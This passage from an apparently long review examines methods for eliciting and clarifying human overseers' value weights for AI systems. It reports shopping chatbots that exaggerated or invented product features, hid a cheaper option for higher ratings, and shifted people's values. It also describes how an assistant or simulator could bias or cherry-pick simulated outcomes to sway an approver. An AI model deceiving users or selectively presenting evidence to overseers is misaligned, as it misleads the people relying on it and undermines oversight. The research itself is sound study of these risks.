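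A shift in the same direction on every case would be easier to detect. The published version of the paper reports 28 moral cases. If people's overall acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (an assumed figure), the pooled comparison would usually detect an average shift of about 12 points. So the check is reasonable evidence that GPT-4's questions didn't make people much more tolerant of theft in general.

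An unchanged group average is much weaker evidence about individuals than about the group. If six people in a group of 30 switch from yes to no and six others switch from no to yes, 40% of the group have changed their minds but the proportion saying yes is the same. A model that talks to each person about their own concerns might well push different people in different directions. An overseer needs to know whether the weight they personally give a value has changed, which group averages can't show.

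The comparison group had also just spent up to five minutes writing about the same topic. If people form preferences while expressing them, that writing could have changtheir views too. The check can at best show whether the model's questions had a different effect from unaided writing, not whether people's judgments changed.

### Calculating which question to ask

GATE prompts GPT-4 to ask the most informative question but cannot measure whether it does. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal et al., 2024) adds a measure. Its system, OPEN, chooses each question by its expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the person's weights, on average.

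Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits. If the possible weights have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before it is asked minus the average entropy after it is answered, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

Suppose an assistant knows the approver's weight on usefulness is either 0.4 or 0.6, and considers both equally likely. The entropy is 1 bit. The assistant could ask the approver to choose between systems B (70 for usefulness and 85 for safety) and D (80 and 75). With a weight of 0.4, B wins by 79 to 77, and with a weight of 0.6, D wins by 78 to 76. If the approver always answers according to their weight, the answer reveals the weight and the entropy falls to zero, so the question provides 1 bit of information.

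But these are close calls, and people often waver over those. Suppose that the approver gives the answer that fits their weight only 80% of the time. If they choose D, the probability of 0.6 rises to 80% and the probability of 0.4 falls to 20%. The remaining entropy is

−(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.72 bits

If they choose B, the result is the same with the two weights swapped. The expected gain is therefore 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits, slightly more than a quarter of what a perfectly reliable answer would provide. The gain would be zero if the answer were no better than a coin toss, or if both weights implied the same answer, as with a question about whether to release a system that is worse than B on both measures.

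This improves on simply halving the range of possible weights, because the calculation allows for errors. OPEN assumes that the probability of choosing one option over another depends on the difference between their total scores:

probability of choosing the first = 1 / (1 + e^−(difference))

On this scale, a person is equally likely to choose either option when the difference between them is zero, and chooses the better one 80% of the time when the difference is about 1.39. The best question is therefore one where the plausible weights imply different choices but the person probably has a clear preference.

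In Handa and colleagues' experiments, which were about news articles, OPEN works in six steps:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science.
2. It ranks them by likely importance. The ranking determines how widely the system's initial guesses about each weight are spread.
3. A separate statistical program considers pairs of options, each with two of the ten features, and picks the pair with the highest expected information gain. There are 45 such options and 990 different pairs of them.
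4. GPT-4 turns the pair into an ordinary question, with an invented example of each option.
5. The program updates its estimates of the weights. It keeps a collection of possible sets of weights, which the researchers call personas, and favors those that fit the person's answer.
6. It uses the updated weights to predict which of two real articles the person would rather read.

The researchers assigned about 40 people to each version of the system. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose between 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. OPEN's predictions improved more, and sooner, than those of a version in which GPT-4 chose and interpreted the questions by itself. Both halves of the system seemed to help. The program predicted choices better than GPT-4 did from the same answers, and its own questions were more useful to it than GPT-4's. People also did significantly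 worse when they had to interpret the program's raw comparisons without GPT-4's wording.

One participant said that GPT-4 ignored much of their input when it asked its own open-ended questions, "as though it had its own 'agenda'". The researchers found that these questions relied too much on the model's prior assumptions about what users like. OPEN still has some of this problem, because GPT-4 chooses the ten features and the system can't add more during the conversation. In oversight, if an approver's list omits "who has to clean up after a failure", the questions won't reveal how much that matters to them.

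Handa and colleagues also asked people to rank the ten features by importance, and these rankings predicted their choices poorly. An overseer's list, such as "safety first, then speed, then cost", may have the same problem. Part of the problem is that a ranking leaves out how much more important one thing is than another. OPEN's predictions got worse when the researchers replaced its weights with a ranking.

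### The assumption behind the calculation

Expected information gain treats the person's weight as fixed and the answers as evidence about it. Preference construction makes this doubtful. Suppose the approver has no view on B and D, picks D on a whim, and then answers the next two similar questions the same way to be consistent. An assistant that treats each answer as independent and 80% reliable will raise its probability for the weight of 0.6 from 50% to 80%, then 94%, then 98%. It will then be nearly certain about a weight that didn't exist before the first question. Its predictions may still be correct, because the approver will probably stay consistent for the rest of the session.

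More recent systems refine the choice of questions but mostly keep the assumption. *VISTA* (2026) selects survey questions by how much they should reveal about the person's answers to a target set of questions, rather than about their values in general. It stops when the best remaining question should provide less than a set fraction of the information expected from the best first question. A rule like that would help an overseer who has only 20 minutes.

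Other work has tested questioning in shopping and entertainment. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), a shopping assistant model chooses questions in ordinary language by information gain, which made it more likely to find the product a customer wanted. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), a questioner model asks first about broad preferences, such as a film's genre, and then about details, such as its humor. These settings are easier than oversight because a customer can look at a product and decide whether they like it, while an approver may never find out whether they gave safety the right weight.

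*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) tests assistants on simulated users with hidden preferences. Success rates rose, often to nearly 100%, when the simulated users volunteered information instead of waiting for questions. This suggests that the assistants could easily act on preferences once they knew them, but had difficulty finding them out. Because the simulated users' preferences were written in advance, the test can't show whether questioning changes a person's values. Li and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 was a poor substitute for human participants on a moral question when instructed, for example, to follow a Kantian code of ethics, although it did well on tasks involving articles and email addresses.

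### Suggesting what a person might have missed

Some researchers accept that people construct their preferences, and try to help them do it. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment. It helps a person work out what they mean by a value such as respect, then uses the conversation to judge an AI agent's behavior on their behalf. It does this with a reward model like InstructGPT's, but for one person.

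In the first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched a simulated agent pick apples on a small grid. The grid contained four orchards belonging to different agents, with apples and garbage scattered around. The participants had to say whether the main agent was behaving respectfully.

The system first sorts many recordings of the agent into groups of similar behavior and shows the person a typical one from each group. The person explains in a few sentences whether the behavior was respectful. A language model then guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others. For example, it might guess that the person cares about whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and suggest also considering whether the agent picks up garbage or steals apples. The person responds and, if their view has changed, can explain the same recordings again. The researchers call this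 the preference construction loop.

In the uncertainty reduction loop, which comes next, the model estimates the probability that the person would call each of a new set of recordings respectful. It then asks about the one with the highest uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the difference between the probabilities of "respectful" and "not respectful". A recording with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 scores 0.90, and one with 0.99 and 0.01 scores 0.02. The system adds the person's explanation to the conversation and repeats the process until its uncertainty is low enough. To save time, the studies ran each loop only once.

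Participants then labeled 50 recordings, and the researchers tested the system on 20 of these. It reached a balanced accuracy of 68%, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on respectful and disrespectful behavior, so guessing scores 50%. In the second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. The system's ordinary accuracy was 65%, compared with 53% without the dialogue. This 12-point gain is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 27 points.

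A simpler method did better on the car dilemmas. Blair and colleagues trained a small neural network for each participant on 30 of that person's labels, and it was right 79% of the time. A single network trained on everyone's labels reached 77%. The dialogue system had only six examples per person to learn from, but it took longer to use. People spent an average of 18.5 minutes on the dialogue and just under 12 minutes labeling all 50 dilemmas, so 30 labels would have taken about seven minutes.

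The network had an advantage because the researchers gave it each dilemma as a list of 26 numbers describing features someone had already chosen. A different kind of network that had to work from pictures reached only 67% accuracy after 30 labels. On the apple-picking task, where the network received only a map of the grid, its balanced accuracy after 30 labels per person was 59%, well below the dialogue system's. A network trained on all 21 participants' labels did no better than chance, because people's ideas of respect differed so much. One person cared only about whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others each used seven features.

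A dialogue seems most useful when people disagree and nobody has listed the relevant features. If an overseer already knows what matters, labeling 30 cases may be quicker and more accurate.

### Learning a value or shaping it

In all of these human experiments, participants labeled the test cases after the dialogue. A model can therefore score well either by learning what someone thought or by changing what they think.

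Interviews with Blair and colleagues' participants suggest that both happened. Several people moved from a simple definition of respect, often about staying within boundaries, to a more complicated one. At least five said the system's suggestions had prompted them to reconsider their definition, though another kept their original view. Seven of the 21 went back through the preference construction loop. The researchers see this as a benefit of reflection, and it may well have been, since a person who had never considered garbage might be glad the system mentioned it.

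But it makes the accuracy figures hard to interpret. Suppose a participant at first judges an agent only by whether it stayed in its orchard. The model suggests garbage as a criterion, and the participant adopts it, which changes their answers to 4 of the 20 test cases. A predictor that perfectly matched the new definition would score 100%, while one that perfectly matched the original would score only 80%, even though it was right about what the participant thought at the start.

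The comparison in these studies has this weakness. Blair, Larson and Law (2024) explain in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, an earlier and longer account of the work, that each participant used only the full system. For the version without reflection, the researchers used what the person had said before the model made its suggestions. They tested both versions on labels the person gave afterwards. If the suggestions changed people's definitions, the version without reflection was predicting new judgments from old explanations. Some of the nine-point advantage could come from this change and some from the extra information in the longer conversation, and the design can't separate the two.

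GATE and OPEN have the same problem to a lesser degree, since their questions weren't meant to change anyone's mind. Li and colleagues told participants not to follow their earlier answers if a test case made them feel differently, but couldn't confirm that people complied. Someone who has just told a chatbot that stealing from a corporation is acceptable may want to stay consistent with that answer when judging a test case.

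A better experiment would ask people to judge some cases before the dialogue and again afterwards. It would also need a control group who had no dialogue, because people's answers to hard questions change from day to day anyway, as they did in the kidney experiments. Judging cases beforehand could itself lead people to form preferences, so some participants should skip that stage. The researchers could test the model's predictions against both sets of answers. If the model predicted the later answers much better than the earlier ones, and the control group's answers hadn't changed in the same way, the dialogue probably shaped the later answers.

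Stronger models won't solve this problem. GATE and OPEN used GPT-4, and Blair and colleagues say they used GPT-3.5, although their earlier account names GPT-4 Turbo as the model that made the suggestions. All of these are far behind the best models of 2026. A newer model would probably ask better questions and predict more accurately, but it might also suggest considerations that people find harder to resist, and either ability would raise its score.

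People may also form preferences about how a system questions them. Participants in *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) began to do so as they gained experience with the system. Three of them then used it for their own tasks over three days, which is too few people to show how such preferences usually develop. If an assistant adapts to these preferences, an overseer who dislikes awkward questions might gradually stop getting any.

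The closest thing to the missing experiment is *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), which measured people's general values instead of their judgments of particular cases. In the study, 200 American adults wrote advice for people facing three real dilemmas, one after another, and completed a values questionnaire each time. On the second dilemma, some participants talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had told to act as thinking partners and not to recommend an action or argue for any value. A control group read a fixed set of AI-written considerations but couldn't reply. Experiments such as *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) instead test how far a chatbot can move people when it is instructed to persuade them.

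Even so, people who had talked to a model moved more towards values concerned with their own interests than the control group did, particularly self-enhancement, which includes achievement and power. The shift was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model. It had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which involved no AI.

Li and colleagues' check could easily have missed an effect of this size. Their comparison of 30 people with 91 would have had slightly less than an even chance of detecting a shift of 0.4 standard deviations in how readily people accept theft. The two findings are therefore compatible, although a conversation may affect answers to a questionnaire about general values more or less than it affects a judgment about stolen bread.

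Rahman and colleagues found the effect immediately after the conversation. That is when participants in the GATE, OPEN and apple-picking experiments labeled their test cases, and when an overseer would naturally write down the weight they had just worked out. A shift that fades by the next task could still have a lasting effect if a developer has already used that weight to train a system. Rahman and colleagues' participants would have struggled to notice the shift themselves, since their opinions of the chatbot didn't predict whose values had moved.

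## Do people judge better after seeing simulated consequences?

When overseers are only asked questions, they have to imagine the outcomes they are weighing. An approver may say that 25 points of safety matter as much as 20 of usefulness without having seen what a system with a safety score of 60 does to an office in a month. A consequence simulation would show the approver those effects before asking for a judgment. In the main experiment on this idea, people rated a chatbot's advice much more accurately once they knew how it had turned out. However, the experiment corrected people's forecasts rather than their values. Simulated outcomes can also mislead people, especially if they are vivid or chosen by an interested party.

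### How an assistant can inflate a forecast

Someone who rates advice as soon as they receive it has to predict how well it will work, and much of what they believe about it comes from the assistant they are rating. An assistant trained to earn high ratings can therefore succeed by giving better advice or by making its advice sound better. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT, encourages assistants to make their advice sound better. They call the result "positive illusion", in which the model invents or exaggerates good features and plays down bad ones.

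Their remedy, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, delays the rating until the evaluator has seen a simulated outcome. After the assistant gives its advice and the person decides what to do, a world model (a model that predicts what happens next) produces this simulation. The assistant then learns from the evaluator's rating.

The theory compares two ways of valuing a conversation. Let s be a possible state of the world (such as whether a television really has the advertised screen), and let z be the person's state of mind after talking to the assistant. U(s, z) is how well things go for the person, by their own fixed preferences, if the world is in state s and they act on z. Then, adding up over all the possible states,

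foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × U(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) × U(s, z)

In the first formula, b(s | z) is the probability the person gives to each state, which the assistant can change by talking to them. In the second, P(s) is the world model's probability, which the assistant can't change if the world model doesn't take the conversation as input. The person's state of mind still affects the hindsight value, but only through what they do.

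### One television

In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a simulated customer needs 8K resolution and wants the cheapest television that has it. The chatbot can see the specifications but the customer can't. Televisions A and C both have 8K resolution and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Television B costs $1,010, but its listing doesn't give a resolution.

The researchers score the purchase by a fixed rule, which they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying something that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. The possible scores are therefore:

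- nothing: 0
- A: 1,438 / 1,860 ≈ 0.77
- B: −1, assuming that an unspecified resolution counts as a failure
- C: 1,438 / 1,438 = 1

A chatbot trained on immediate ratings correctly told the customer that A and C had 8K resolution. It then recommended B, which did not, as the most affordable 8K option, and the customer bought it. If the chatbot's claim made the customer 95% sure that B was suitable, the foresight value of buying B was 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90, and the customer had good reason to leave a good rating. If the customer had seen a simulation of the television arriving without 8K resolution, the value would have been −1 instead. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

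This was typical of the training runs. Liang and colleagues trained small versions of Meta's Llama models as shopping assistants, and a larger Llama model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the feedback. With one training method, the assistant trained on immediate feedback averaged 0.97 for satisfaction, on a scale from −1 to 1, and −0.71 for true utility. The assistant trained on hindsight feedback averaged only 0.41 for satisfaction but 0.18 for true utility.

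The simulation didn't have to be very good. When the researchers used the assistant's own small model to simulate outcomes, true utility was still 0.12. They argue that this worked because the assistant can't exploit simulation errors that are unrelated to what it told the customer.

Simulations that look further ahead leave less room for error. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error from stopping after N steps. If each step can be worth between 0 and 1, and each counts γ times as much as the one before, the comparison between two assistants can be wrong by at most γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the error could be as large as 9, out of a possible total of 10, when evaluators see no steps ahead, but only about 0.05 when they see 50. This is more reassuring for a television, whose faults show up quickly, than for an AI system whose worst effects may take years to appear. The proof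 also covers only the error from stopping early, and assumes that what the evaluator sees before then is accurate.

### What 200 shoppers showed

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each person shopped for one item and was given a requirement it had to meet. Half used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used the one trained with hindsight. They asked about features and prices, received answers the chatbot had generated in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service out of 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which the researchers used to measure regret.

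| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost equal, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served people better. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility. After people learned the outcome, their average rating of that chatbot fell by more than a point, while ratings of the other hardly changed.

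This is good evidence that knowing the outcome improves people's ratings, but these shoppers saw the true outcome, not a simulated one that might have been wrong. The study used simulated outcomes only in training, where the customer and judge were also simulated.

Liang and colleagues checked the simulated judge against people by having 30 people compare a pair of chatbots in each of ten scenarios. The model's preference matched the majority's every time. This is encouraging, but a judge that agreed with the majority only three-quarters of the time would still match all ten in about one such check out of 18. Agreement with a majority is also weak evidence that a model can stand in for one particular overseer.

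### A better forecast is not a better weight

The shoppers had no values to clarify, because the researchers told them what they needed. A real buyer might take an 8K television home, find that they can't see the difference, and wish they had bought a cheaper one. The true utility rule can't account for that discovery because it takes the requirement as given, just as the theory holds the person's preferences fixed in both the foresight and the hindsight value.

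The result therefore concerns the facts behind an overseer's judgment. If a simulated month with system A showed breaches that the testers had missed, an approver who gives usefulness a weight of 0.58 might switch to B without any change in values. Liang and colleagues measured this kind of improvement.

The approver might also watch a simulated breach, decide they had been taking breaches too lightly, and lower their weight from 0.58 to 0.50. This is much closer to value clarification, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would be an improvement. The two changes can happen together, and both lead to B. An assistant could tell them apart by asking the approver, before and after the simulation, how many breaches they expect and how bad each one would be.

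### Who picks the outcomes

Hindsight ratings are safer than immediate ones only if the simulated outcomes don't depend on what the assistant said or what it is rewarded for. Liang and colleagues' method therefore leaves the conversation out of the world model's prompt. They argue that this means a capable world model doesn't have to be aligned. This is plausible if the model's errors are accidental, but less so if the model is misaligned and can work out what its simulations are for, since it could then bias them without seeing the conversation.

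The protection also fails if a developer trains the assistant to write the simulations and rewards it for the ratings people give after reading them. Rosier simulations would then earn higher ratings, so the assistant would again be rewarded for pleasing people, this time through the simulations. Liang and colleagues succeeded using the assistant's own model as the simulator, but they never rewarded it for pleasing simulations, so their results don't test this.

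Even an accurate simulator is little protection if the assistant chooses which results to show. Suppose a simulator runs system A for 100 separate months and serious breaches occur in 10 of them. The assistant could show the approver five genuine months without a breach. The approver couldn't tell from these examples that anything was wrong, because five months drawn at random would contain no breach about 58% of the time. With 30 months drawn at random, this would happen only about 2% of the time. An overseer should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and have something other than the assistant draw them.

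A similar problem arose in training. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $950 one and said it was the only one that met the requirement. The customer overpaid by $180, but the purchase still scores 770 / 950 ≈ 0.81 by the researchers' rule. During training, the evaluator had learned only about the item the customer bought, so the chatbot was not penalized for concealing a better one. Liang and colleagues also trained a version with full information about every option, which is easy to supply for three dishwashers but harder for a decision about an AI system. At a minimum, an overseer should see simulations of the options they are about to reject.

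### Predicting one's own reaction

A person who forecasts an outcome correctly may still be wrong about how much they will mind it. Psychologists call predictions of one's own feelings affective forecasts. The best-known finding about them is the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strong future feelings will be or how long they will last. If overseers have this bias, simulations might help by showing them what living with an outcome is like.

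The evidence for the bias is mixed. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* notes that people overestimate how bad they will feel if their presidential candidate loses, but that other studies found underestimates or accurate forecasts. According to *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, Levine and colleagues attribute a large part of the apparent bias to how most questionnaires work. They argue that people predict their feelings about an event quite well, but that these predictions seem exaggerated when researchers measure their feelings in general instead.

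People mostly make small errors when they predict their feelings in everyday life. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, asked 209 people each evening for a week how they would feel the next day, then asked them up to nine times that day how they felt. On a scale from 0 to 100, people overestimated their positive feelings by about 3 points and their negative feelings by about 6. They were less accurate about the coming week as a whole, overestimating their negative feelings by 16 points. In a second study, 69 people each morning named the thing they were least looking forward to. It made them feel slightly less bad than they had expected, by 0.16 points on a five-point scale.

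Moeck and colleagues conclude that people are reasonably accurate at predicting how they will feel, particularly whether a day will be better or worse than usual. But when people expected to feel 10 points more positive than they usually did, they felt only 2.6 points more positive on average.

Someone who exaggerates good and bad outcomes by the same proportion will still get the tradeoff between them right, so errors matter most for value weights when they are lopsided. In *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, people who made offers about how to divide resources overestimated both kinds of reaction by roughly the same proportion. They expected an average reaction of 7.05 to a good outcome and felt 6.35 (an 11% overestimate), and expected 6.29 for a bad one and felt 5.78 (9%). Moeck and colleagues' daily figures are more lopsided, since people overestimated their positive feelings by about 8%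 and their negative feelings by about 24%. An overseer who set weights using forecasts like those would give too much weight to avoiding bad outcomes.

But the lopsidedness depends on when researchers ask. When asked at the end of the day, people remembered their negative feelings as about as strong as they had predicted. Whether their predictions were mistaken depends on whether the feeling at the time matters more than the memory of it, which is partly a question about values.

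A weight also reflects more than how the overseer expects to feel. The approver who releases system A may never meet anyone harmed by a breach, and can think the breach matters a great deal without expecting to feel anything. A simulation might still help them understand what a breach would be like for someone else, but a more accurate forecast of their own feelings would be irrelevant to the weight.

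### Talking to a future self

Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, simulated what it would be like to live with a choice. They recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who were facing a real decision, such as whether to go to medical school or law school. For each participant, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the memories of an older self who had taken one of the options. Each participant then talked for at least seven minutes with an animated, aged picture of themselves that spoke in a copy of their voice.

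Some participants met a future self from only one of their two options, some met one from each, and some also met one from a third option that the system had suggested. A control group thought about the decision in their usual way. Afterwards, 18.4% of those who had met only the self from their first option had switched to it, compared with 8.1% of the control group. Of those who had met only the self from their second option, 15.4% had switched to it, compared with 5.3% or 2.7% of the control group (the paper gives both figures). Neither difference was significant by the usual standard.

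Showing people both options had the clearest effect. Of the 38 people who met a future self from each option, 34.2% switched options, compared with 10.8% of the control group. They switched in both directions, so the simulation didn't push everyone towards the same choice. It isn't clear that their new choices were better. On average, meeting future selves didn't reduce people's conflict about their decision any more than being in the control group did. Some of the switching may have come from spending longer on the question, since the control group could move on whenever they liked.

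The researchers also designed every future to be the best realistic version of its path. This treats the options equally but leaves out much of what makes them different. If an approver saw the best realistic month with system A and with system B, neither month would include a breach. A would look better because it is more useful, and the approver would learn nothing about its main drawback.

Eight of the 40 people who were offered a third option chose it, whereas only one of the 37 people in the control group chose something outside their original two options. The third option may have been a good idea they had missed, like the system C that an approver should ask about before giving up either usefulness or safety. But they heard about it from a contented older version of themselves, which may have swayed them, and the study had no group that simply read the suggestion on a list.

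### One story against a hundred cases

Designers of patient decision aids have long worried about the effect of personal stories. Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, review an experiment by Ubel in which people chose whether to have heart bypass surgery, the more effective but more invasive treatment. Without patients' stories, 58% chose surgery, compared with 34% when a disproportionate number of stories came from one side and 37% when the numbers were proportionate. Making the stories proportionate did little to remove their effect, so an assistant could influence an overseer even with a representative set of simulated cases.

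In a vaccination study described in the same review, stories made people think that side effects were less likely but more severe. Emotional stories had more effect on perceived risk, but adding detail made no difference. Likelihood is a factual matter, while severity is partly a matter of how much weight to give the harm. An overseer who watched a simulated breach might similarly think breaches happen less often but give each one more weight. Their overall verdict could then stay the same even though both the estimate and the weight had changed.

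Showing statistics as pictures can reduce the influence of anecdotes. According to Trevena and colleagues, anecdotes had no significant effect on treatment choices when people also saw pictographs, diagrams that show, for example, how many patients out of 100 have each outcome. *Do personal stories make patient decision aids more effective?* reports a different experiment in which readers still leaned towards the storyteller's choice after seeing a summary table. Designers can also leave the outcome out of the story. In the experiments in *Decision aids to prepare patients for shared decision making*, patients described how they had made a decision but not how it turned out, and their stories had no significant effect on which treatment readers preferred. Consequence simulations can't leave out the outcome because they are meant to show it.

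Stories may do harm even when nobody intends to persuade. *Features of Computer-Based Decision Aids*, which combines many trials, found that patient narratives reduced the quality of people's decisions, though most of the trials didn't report what kind of story they used. It is probably sensible for an overseer to see a diagram of all 100 simulated months first, and then open a few at random to understand what a breach involves.

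### Scenarios for people who make policy

Researchers have begun using language models to write possible futures for policymakers. In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), people read a short story about a harm from AI and a version rewritten as if a policy were in force. They rated how severe, widespread and plausible the harm was in each. Half read the rewritten version first, so that the order wouldn't bias the comparison.

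Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, extend this to far more policies than people could read about. For political manipulation, members of the public had proposed 31 possible measures, which can be combined in more than two billion ways. A model rewrites the stories under different combinations, and a model adjusted to match the public's ratings scores the results. The total score for a combination is

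α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public support

The researchers judged the costs as an expert panel, and members of the public rated the measures for priority and agreement. Harm reduction is itself weighted, with 0.65 for severity and 0.35 for reach, meaning how many people the harm affects. If a policy lowers a story's severity from 4 to 3 and its reach from 4 to 3.5, the reduction is 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 ≈ 0.83.

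Users can change α, β and γ and see which combinations do best. When all three counted equally, only a few cheap and popular measures remained, whereas prioritizing harm reduction produced a long and varied list. This may help an overseer who can't state a weight, since they can see what each weight would commit them to and decide which result they could defend. It is the same exercise as finding that system D wins between 0.50 and 0.60, but with many more options.

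The harm scores are the weakest part. They measure how much milder a story sounds after a model has rewritten it with the policy in place, so an ineffective policy will score well if the model's story wrongly shows it working. Barnett and colleagues state that they measure perceived rather than actual harm reduction, and they intend the results to show which policies deserve proper evaluation. An overseer who took the scores as forecasts would make the same mistake as the customer who believed the chatbot about the television.

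Simulations can be useful without being good forecasts. In *WhatIf*, Li, Shirado and colleagues (2026) simulated 12,278 people at a university's outdoor graduation ceremony. A language model decided where each simulated person wanted to go and why, and a separate program moved them through the crowd. Five emergency planners could block an exit, reword an announcement or add a fire, and watch what happened. They found weaknesses in their plans and questioned their assumptions when the simulated crowd behaved unexpectedly. An earlier study of a campus event, *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, 2025), found that such simulations influenced volunteer training and evacuation procedures without producing forecasts.

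A planner who notices that nobody has staffed the north exit can go and check, even if the simulation was unrealistic, but there is no similar way to check how much weight a value should get. The planners also based arguments on the reasons that individual simulated people gave for their actions. This helped them understand the crowd, but it can also lead people to give a single story more weight than the statistics.

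Simulated people are a particularly doubtful guide to what real people would think after reflection. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares language-model agents with members of the public in a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. The agents were based on real respondents' survey records, but they reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions changed after people studied the arguments and discussed them for three days. Agents that debated each other weren't consistently closer to the real panel than agents that reasoned alone. An approver who wants to know how the staff would feel about re-checking everything system A does would learn more by asking some of them.

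## Do argument maps and structured disagreement improve moral reasoning?

An overseer who has answered an assistant's questions and seen where each option leads may still have bad reasons for how much weight they give a value. Argument mapping and debate with an opponent are meant to expose those reasons to criticism. Students who spend a semester mapping arguments get better at analysing them, but the main trials measured logic and essay writing, not moral judgment. AI versions of both methods are mostly untested, and the models behind them are better at producing fluent arguments than at evaluating them.

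### Building a map

Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, describe a common way to draw an argument map. Each claim is a sentence in its own box. A reason is a group of claims under a green bracket labeled "because", and an objection is a group under a red bracket labeled "however". Claims belong in the same group if they support the conclusion only when combined. A dashed border marks an unstated premise that the argument needs.

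Suppose that the approver choosing between systems A and B is inclined to give safety more weight than usefulness, which means a weight on usefulness below 0.50. Written as a list instead of boxes, a short map might look like this:

- (1) A point of safety should count for more than a point of usefulness.
  - Because:
    - (2a) A breach of permissions can do harm that nobody can reverse.
    - (2b) Staff can later catch up on work that a less useful system leaves undone.
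    - (2c, unstated) Irreversible harm matters more than a delay people can make up.
  - Because:
    - (3) The testers may have missed some of A's breaches.
  - However:
    - (4a) A less useful system leaves some people without help they need now.
    - (4b, unstated) Leaving them without help is as bad as a breach.
      - However, against 4a:
        - (5) B is still useful enough to help most of them.

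The approver started with claim 2a, then added 2b and 2c by asking what else had to be true for 2a to support the conclusion. Claims 2a and 2b are factual, so test results or a talk with the staff could settle them. Claim 2c is a value judgment, and the approver may never have examined it before writing it down. If 2b is false, the first reason fails, however frightening the breaches are.

Claim 3 is in the wrong place because it is a doubt about A's safety score and doesn't affect how much a point of safety matters. If the approver lowers A's score because of it and also raises the weight on safety, they count the same doubt twice.

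The map doesn't supply an exact weight. An approver who accepts claim 1 has a weight below 0.50 and should choose B. An approver who rejects it could have a weight of 0.52, which still favors B, or 0.70, which favors A. Some software lets people draw a thicker line for a stronger reason, but they have to judge the strength themselves.

The map helps mainly by keeping the objection in view. Davies argues in *Computer-Aided Argument Mapping* that people can attend to only a few parts of a complex debate at once, and usually pick the parts that support what they already think.

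### What mapping did for students

Most of the evidence comes from university courses in critical thinking. Researchers usually report students' gains as an effect size, which is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the scores, as *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* explains. An effect size of 0.7 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 76th percentile of the original scores.

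Van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, pooled 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-semester course based on argument mapping. The average effect size was about 0.7, and 0.85 in the 15 studies with the most intensive practice. In their reviews, other researchers estimated gains of 0.11 from a semester of college and 0.34 from critical thinking courses in general, so mapping courses look about twice as effective as critical thinking courses in general.

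This comparison is weaker than it sounds because the figures come from different students taking different tests. Van Gelder, who helped devise the method, acknowledges that nobody had run a large randomized trial. In a 2006 blog post, *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains*, he complained that outside attempts to test the method usually produced worse results because they left out something crucial, especially practice. The pattern in his pooled studies supports this explanation. But if any disappointing result can be blamed on too little practice, it is hard to see what evidence would count against the method.

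Cullen and colleagues compared 105 first-year Princeton students who took a 12-week seminar between 2013 and 2017 with a control group of 56 first-years, recruited mainly from those who had wanted a place in the seminar but not got one. Seminar students mapped arguments from philosophy papers and received weekly feedback. Both groups took the logical reasoning section of the American law school admission test at the start and end of the semester. Seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, and control students 0.5 more, an effect size of 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). The seminar students had started with slightly lower scores, which left them more room to improve. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated the seminar students' advantage at 1.5 questions.

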